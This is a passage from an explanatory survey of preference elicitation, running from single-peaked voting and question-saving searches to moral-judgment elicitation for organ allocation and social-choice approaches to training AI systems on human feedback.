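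If the elicitor relies on an earlier voter's ranking instead of the line, both that voter's preferences and the current voter's must fit the line. If 10% of voters are independent exceptions, 19% of the checks can fail. Conitzer recommends using the previous voter's ranking each time, or at least changing the reference ranking if too many checks fail, because one unusual reference could spoil the questioning of everyone else.

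The check works well when a few voters ignore the line and the rest follow it exactly, but badly when many voters each make a small exception. In Conitzer's example, eight candidates are placed from left to right as a1 to a8. A very left-wing voter who is friends with a5 moves that candidate up one place and votes a1 > a2 > a3 > a5 > a4 > a6 > a7 > a8.

The search starts by comparing a4 with a5. The voter prefers a5, the friend, so the elicitor looks for a favorite on the right and settles on a5. It then produces the ranking a5 > a4 > a3 > a2 > a1 > a6 > a7 > a8, which puts a1, the voter's real favorite, fifth. Three of the seven checks fail, although the voter moved only one candidate by one place.

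Conitzer left this kind of exception as an open problem. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025) offers a partial answer for numerical ratings. It allows the middle of three candidates to be rated below both others by up to a small fixed amount, and gives a procedure for finding a suitable line from imprecise ratings. An elicitor that asks only for comparisons cannot determine how small an exception is.

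### How often real votes fit

In 2009 Conitzer knew of no study measuring how often voters' preferences are single-peaked. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, searched for the line of candidates that best fit the ballots in two constituencies of the 2002 Irish general election. They used only ballots that ranked every candidate.

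| Constituency | Candidates | Complete ballots | Fit the best line | Fit the best pair of lines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin West | 9 | 3,800 | 2.9% | 65.7% |
| Dublin North | 12 | 3,662 | 0.4% | 47.3% |

These shares are higher than chance, since only about 0.07% of all possible rankings of nine candidates are single-peaked on a given line. But they are far too low for Conitzer's methods to save questions. In Dublin North, the outward search and the check would take up to 25 questions, and the elicitor would still have to sort the candidates for nearly every voter.

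Using two lines instead of one fits voters' preferences much better because the assumption is much weaker: a voter must prefer x to y only if x lies between the voter's favorite and y on both lines. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker assumption also lets the elicitor predict less about each voter, so the elicitor has to ask more questions. With two lines, majority cycles and strategic answers also become possible again.

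In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) gathered 7,582 elections, mostly from outside politics. Many come from sports results and music charts. Each week's tennis ranking, for example, counts as one vote. They concluded that most algorithms designed for nearly structured votes would probably have little practical use on these data. Most of the elections nevertheless had a Condorcet winner. Such a winner can easily exist when the candidates don't lie on a line, but then the elicitor cannot find it by asking voters only for their favorites.

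Neither study tested votes on budgets or other quantities, where Conitzer expects single-peaked preferences to be most common. Quantities have a numerical order, whereas a left-right spectrum only approximates how voters see politicians. His expectation is plausible, but a group that relies on it should include the check.

An organizer could also accept only single-peaked answers. This would prevent cycles and keep the questioning short, but it would force some voters to misreport their preferences. Conitzer calls the merits of this restriction debatable.

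### Trees, neighboring pairs and STV

Dey and Misra extended Conitzer's approach from candidates on a line to candidates on a tree, such as places along a branching road. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if they are single-peaked along every path through it. The elicitor cuts the tree into paths, finds the voter's ranking on each with Conitzer's method and merges the results. Learning the rankings of n voters over m candidates takes on the order of nm log ℓ questions, where ℓ is the number of end points of the tree.

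A line has two end points, so this gives Conitzer's nm. A star is the other extreme, with every other candidate attached directly to one central candidate. Voters must then rank the central candidate first or second but may order the rest freely, so the elicitor saves almost nothing.

Finding only a winner takes fewer questions on any tree, at most on the order of nm. Peters and Lackner (2020) studied another extension, which suits some scheduling decisions, in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*. Working outward from a voter's favorite would still be possible on a circle, but majority preferences can be cyclic.

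Comparisons between neighbors on a line also show how many voters rank each candidate first. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) calculates a candidate's share of first places as the share of voters who prefer the candidate to its right-hand neighbor minus the share who prefer its left-hand neighbor to it. On the nine ballots, six voters prefer b to c and four prefer a to b, so b is the favorite of two voters. A pollster could therefore ask a different sample of voters about each neighboring pair and still estimate the median favorite.

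Knowing the candidates' order on the line also reduces the communication that STV needs. De Panafieu and colleagues showed that when a voter's candidate is eliminated, the voter's next choice must be the nearest remaining candidate on the left or right, so the voter can report it with one bit instead of naming a candidate. This reduces the total to the order of n log m bits for n voters and m candidates. With 16 candidates, the procedure needs at most 5.9 bits per voter on average, about half as many as without the line.

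Their example has 18 voters and five candidates, numbered 0 to 4 along the line. Naming a favorite takes 3 bits per voter, or 54 in total. Candidate 1 drops out first, and its two supporters send one bit each. Candidate 4 drops out next, but its three supporters send nothing, because candidate 4 is at the end of the line and their votes must go to candidate 3. Candidate 2 then drops out, its five supporters send one bit each, and candidate 3 wins 10 votes to 8. The total is 61 bits, compared with 69 if voters had to name their next choice among the remaining candidates each time.

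## 2012 to 2026: approximate winners and people's judgments for AI systems

The papers from 2002 to 2009 assume that the elicitor has to find the exact winner and that each voter has a fixed ranking and reports it without error. Later work dropped both assumptions. Accepting an approximate winner reduces the communication needed, and people who judge moral cases for AI systems often give different answers when they see the same case again.

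### Accepting a good enough winner

*Triadic Consensus* (2012), which proposes a randomized way for crowds to vote, credits Conitzer with raising the idea of reducing communication through approximation. Approximation requires a measure of how good an approximate winner is. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues use a measure called distortion. They assume that each voter has one point of value to divide among the candidates. A candidate's welfare is the total it receives from all voters, and a rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's welfare to the chosen candidate's.

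Even with complete rankings this ratio can be large, because rankings don't show how strongly voters feel. Suppose a wins on the nine ballots. In the worst case, a's four supporters are almost indifferent and give each candidate a third of a point, c's three supporters each give c their whole point, and b's two supporters each split their point equally between b and c. Then c's welfare is 16/3 and a's is 4/3, a ratio of 4. The worst-case ratio is 5 if c wins and 7 if b wins. By this measure a is the safest choice, despite losing to both others head-to-head, because each first place guarantees a candidate at least a third of a point and a has the most first places.

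Mandal and colleagues determined the lowest distortion possible for a given number of bits from each voter. The table shows orders of growth for m candidates under deterministic voting rules.

| What each voter reports | Bits per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite | log m | m² |
| Favorite, and whether its value is high or low | log m + 1 | At most m√m |
| Complete ranking | m log m | m² |
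| Rough value of every candidate | m log log m | Constant |

With 16 candidates, voters in the second row name their favorite, as in plurality, and also say whether that candidate is worth more than a quarter of a point. In the last row, voters place each candidate in one of five value ranges. This takes at most 38 bits, compared with 45 for a complete ranking, and gives a far stronger guarantee. There is limited room for improvement, since Mandal and colleagues proved that, if the questions are not random, keeping distortion down to d takes at least on the order of m/d² bits per voter.

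Conitzer and Sandholm's 2005 bit counts were for existing voting rules, whereas Mandal and colleagues design the questions and the rule together.

Distortion is an odd standard in some ways, since a lottery that gives every candidate an equal chance, without asking voters anything, has a distortion of at most m, which is better than plurality's m². The number of bits a voter communicates is also a poor measure of effort here, because most people can say which of two budgets they prefer but few have ever divided a point of value among sixteen budgets.

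### Learning moral judgments from pairs of patients

In studies from 2024 on, Conitzer and colleagues at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon examined the second assumption, mostly through kidney allocation. Researchers show a person two hypothetical patients, ask which of them should get the only available kidney, and fit a model that predicts the person's choices in new cases. An AI system that helps allocate kidneys could then use such models.

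The usual model gives each feature of a patient a weight and predicts that the respondent will choose the patient with the higher weighted total. In one pair from these studies, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B has no dependents, has waited one year and could work 30 hours a week. Someone who chooses A gives three dependents and four extra years of waiting combined more weight than 20 extra hours of work a week. Each answer rules out some possible weights, much as each answer in Conitzer's midpoint search ruled out part of the line.

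Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. One method picks the pair whose options score closest under the current estimate of the weights. A Bayesian method tracks how probable different preferences are and picks the pair that should be most informative, typically one whose answer differs across plausible preferences.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared both active methods with random questions in simulations. For each setting, they simulated 50 people with random weights on 3 to 15 features, asked each up to 50 questions, and tested the fitted model on 1,000 other pairs. Both active methods gave more accurate predictions than random questions as long as the simulated people's weights stayed the same and they answered accurately. The researchers then tested what happened when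 they violated one assumption at a time.

Some simulated people changed their weights partway through, for instance by ignoring everything except the feature that had mattered most. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within another ten questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method beat random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes they did worse, because they were choosing questions based on outdated answers.

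Other simulated people followed if-then rules, such as an age cutoff, but the fitted model still used weights. No set of weights could predict these people well, so choosing the questions helped slightly at best.

The effect of noisy answers depended on the source of the noise. When people had fixed weights but made mistakes, mostly on close pairs, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, while the method that picks the closest pair lost its advantage as the noise grew. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither method beat random questions at nearly every noise level.

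An elicitor can guard against some of this, for example by discarding early answers or giving recent ones more weight, but its designers have to know in advance which problem to expect.

The best evidence for active learning comes from an experiment with real people. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked 193 online workers to compare policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each worker answered one set of questions chosen by the algorithm and an equally long set of random ones, in either order. The last question asked which of the two resulting recommendations the worker preferred. The chosen questions did better by 21%. The method allowed for inconsistent answers. The experiment shows that the same number of questions can produce better recommendations, but it doesn't measure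 how many fewer questions an elicitor would need.

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people repeat their judgments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and showed them 60 pairs of kidney patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs returned in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. Many participants dropped out or failed attention checks, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which reuses the data, counts 15 participants in the first study and 40 in the second.

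On controversial pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on average. On the uncontroversial pairs in the larger study, they did so at most 1% of the time. Accidental selections probably don't explain these departures, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

Error rates like these would make the searches Conitzer designed for voters much less reliable. If each answer had a 15% chance of being wrong, the four-question search for a favorite among 16 candidates would finish without a mistake only about half the time.

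In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the features pulled in different directions. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. For 153 people, both the answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both stable.

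Some changes may be improvements. The participants with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue but follow a considered change of mind.

These findings are a problem for active learning, which favors pairs whose answers the model is least able to predict. People are least consistent on pairs they find difficult, so active learning tends to select the questions that get the least reliable answers. In the 2024 simulations, the Bayesian method handled such answers as long as the underlying weights stayed fixed, but the weights fitted to the 153 least stable participants kept shifting.

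### How people say they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about the reasoning behind their answers. They asked which features of a patient should count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for reasons. Two of the pairs were ones on which many participants in the earlier study had changed their answers.

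Half of the interviewees used cutoffs or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight can't capture. One considered only whether a patient had dependent children, not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Others counted dependents only if the children or the patient was young. Several decided by one feature and considered the next only when the patients were close on the first.

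Four of the 20 changed an opinion while explaining it. One dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments. Many said weighing features best described their approach, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones.

The sample is small, and people's accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but the interviews suggest that the wrong-model problem from the simulations is common. Of the interviewees, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with significant human oversight.

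### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

Sandholm's group objects to asking stakeholders about pairs of patients at all. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. They think stakeholders should say what they want a transplant system to achieve, and a computer should work out which patients to prioritize.

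Their questions therefore compare the results of whole policies for heart transplants. One policy might give better survival on the waiting list and 10.4 years of life per donor heart instead of 9.7, but fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The questions use six such measures, and participants can also answer that the options are too close to call.

The method again assumes fixed weights. Each answer rules out part of the remaining space of possible weights, and the next question aims to cut through the center of what is left. After at most 30 questions, the method switches to a second procedure, which guarantees that the estimate eventually comes within a set distance of the true weights if the answers are accurate. In simulations with six measures, random questions did not reach the target precision within 250 questions. The 26 real participants needed 39.8 questions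 on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The study did not test random questions with real people, so only the simulations show that the method needs fewer questions than random questioning.

Zilberstein and colleagues then tested the fitted weights on ten random questions per participant. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding near-ties. Language models that also received participants' written explanations did no better. Weights may suit judgments about policy outcomes better than judgments about patients, but a 20% error rate is still high.

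The average participant put the most weight on years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28). The researchers used these averages to train an allocation policy, then tested it on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. However, a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the exact weights. The elicited weights did shift the policy toward fairness, raising the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%.

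The 26 participants came from academic communities, and the researchers excluded people who gave up partway, after 8.3 questions on average. Questions about outcomes also leave out some of what the kidney interviewees cared about. Someone who thinks past crimes should count against a patient can't express this by choosing between survival rates.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give another reason to look beyond single cases. Someone may want an automated rule not to harm one group disproportionately, but they can't express that aim by judging one pair of patients, because whether a decision about the pair fits the aim depends on the rule's other decisions.

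They also object to forcing people to answer. A person who must choose between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their own mother may have no settled preference, and any answer they give may be arbitrary. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. A report of indecision is informative because it shows that the options are close or that the person's priorities conflict.

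### Feedback for training AI systems

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, this process combines their preferences even though no one explicitly chose a voting rule.

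Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should make these choices deliberately. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its proposals cover three decisions:

- **Whom to ask.** Developers could select a representative sample of the people the system affects, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. Alternatively, those people could elect representatives or delegate their say to others.
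- **In what format.** Feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable for training. Evaluators might choose between comparisons, rankings, ratings and free text, which a language model could convert into preferences.
- **How to combine the answers.** A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule could merge the rankings before training. Or a model could predict how each kind of evaluator would rate a response, and developers could combine predictions for a representative population.

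The paper applies some voting theory directly. In one example, three evaluators' honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6. If the system averages the ratings, the first evaluator can pull the result from 5 down to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6. The median gives the same protection to voters on a line. Another example is near-identical responses, which are common in chatbots and can change the result under some voting rules, including Borda.

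They make much less use of the research on asking fewer questions. The paper cites Conitzer and Sandholm's 2002 and 2005 papers in one sentence, as background on eliciting preferences, and applies none of their results. The 2024 active learning paper cites neither. Active learning is only analogous to the searches on a line, because it ends with an estimate, while those searches end with a ranking that is certain if the assumptions hold. The heart study is more closely connected. It counts bits in the worst case, as the 2005 paper does, to prove that finding the best outcome for two people can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of measures if their preferences may take any form in which more is never worse. The study assumes weights for this reason.

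Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the standard reward model ranks responses exactly as a version of the Borda voting rule would. The 2005 bound for Borda applies to finding the exact winner from a fixed list, so it doesn't imply that every evaluator must supply a complete ranking for training. Training estimates averages from a sample of people and has to extend them to responses that nobody has compared.

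Distortion carries over to training. Halpern and colleagues consider the case where each person makes one comparison and is more likely to choose the response they value more. When η, which measures how reliably they do so, is large, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. A method that works directly with the pairwise preferences achieves this minimum, while standard training has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. More reliable choices increase the worst-case distortion because a reliable choice looks the same whether the person cares a little or a lot.

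Asking more people doesn't always make up for asking each person for only one comparison. If half the population strongly prefers one response and half strongly prefers the other, single comparisons split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared, so a developer who wants to avoid polarizing responses can't tell the two cases apart. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed.
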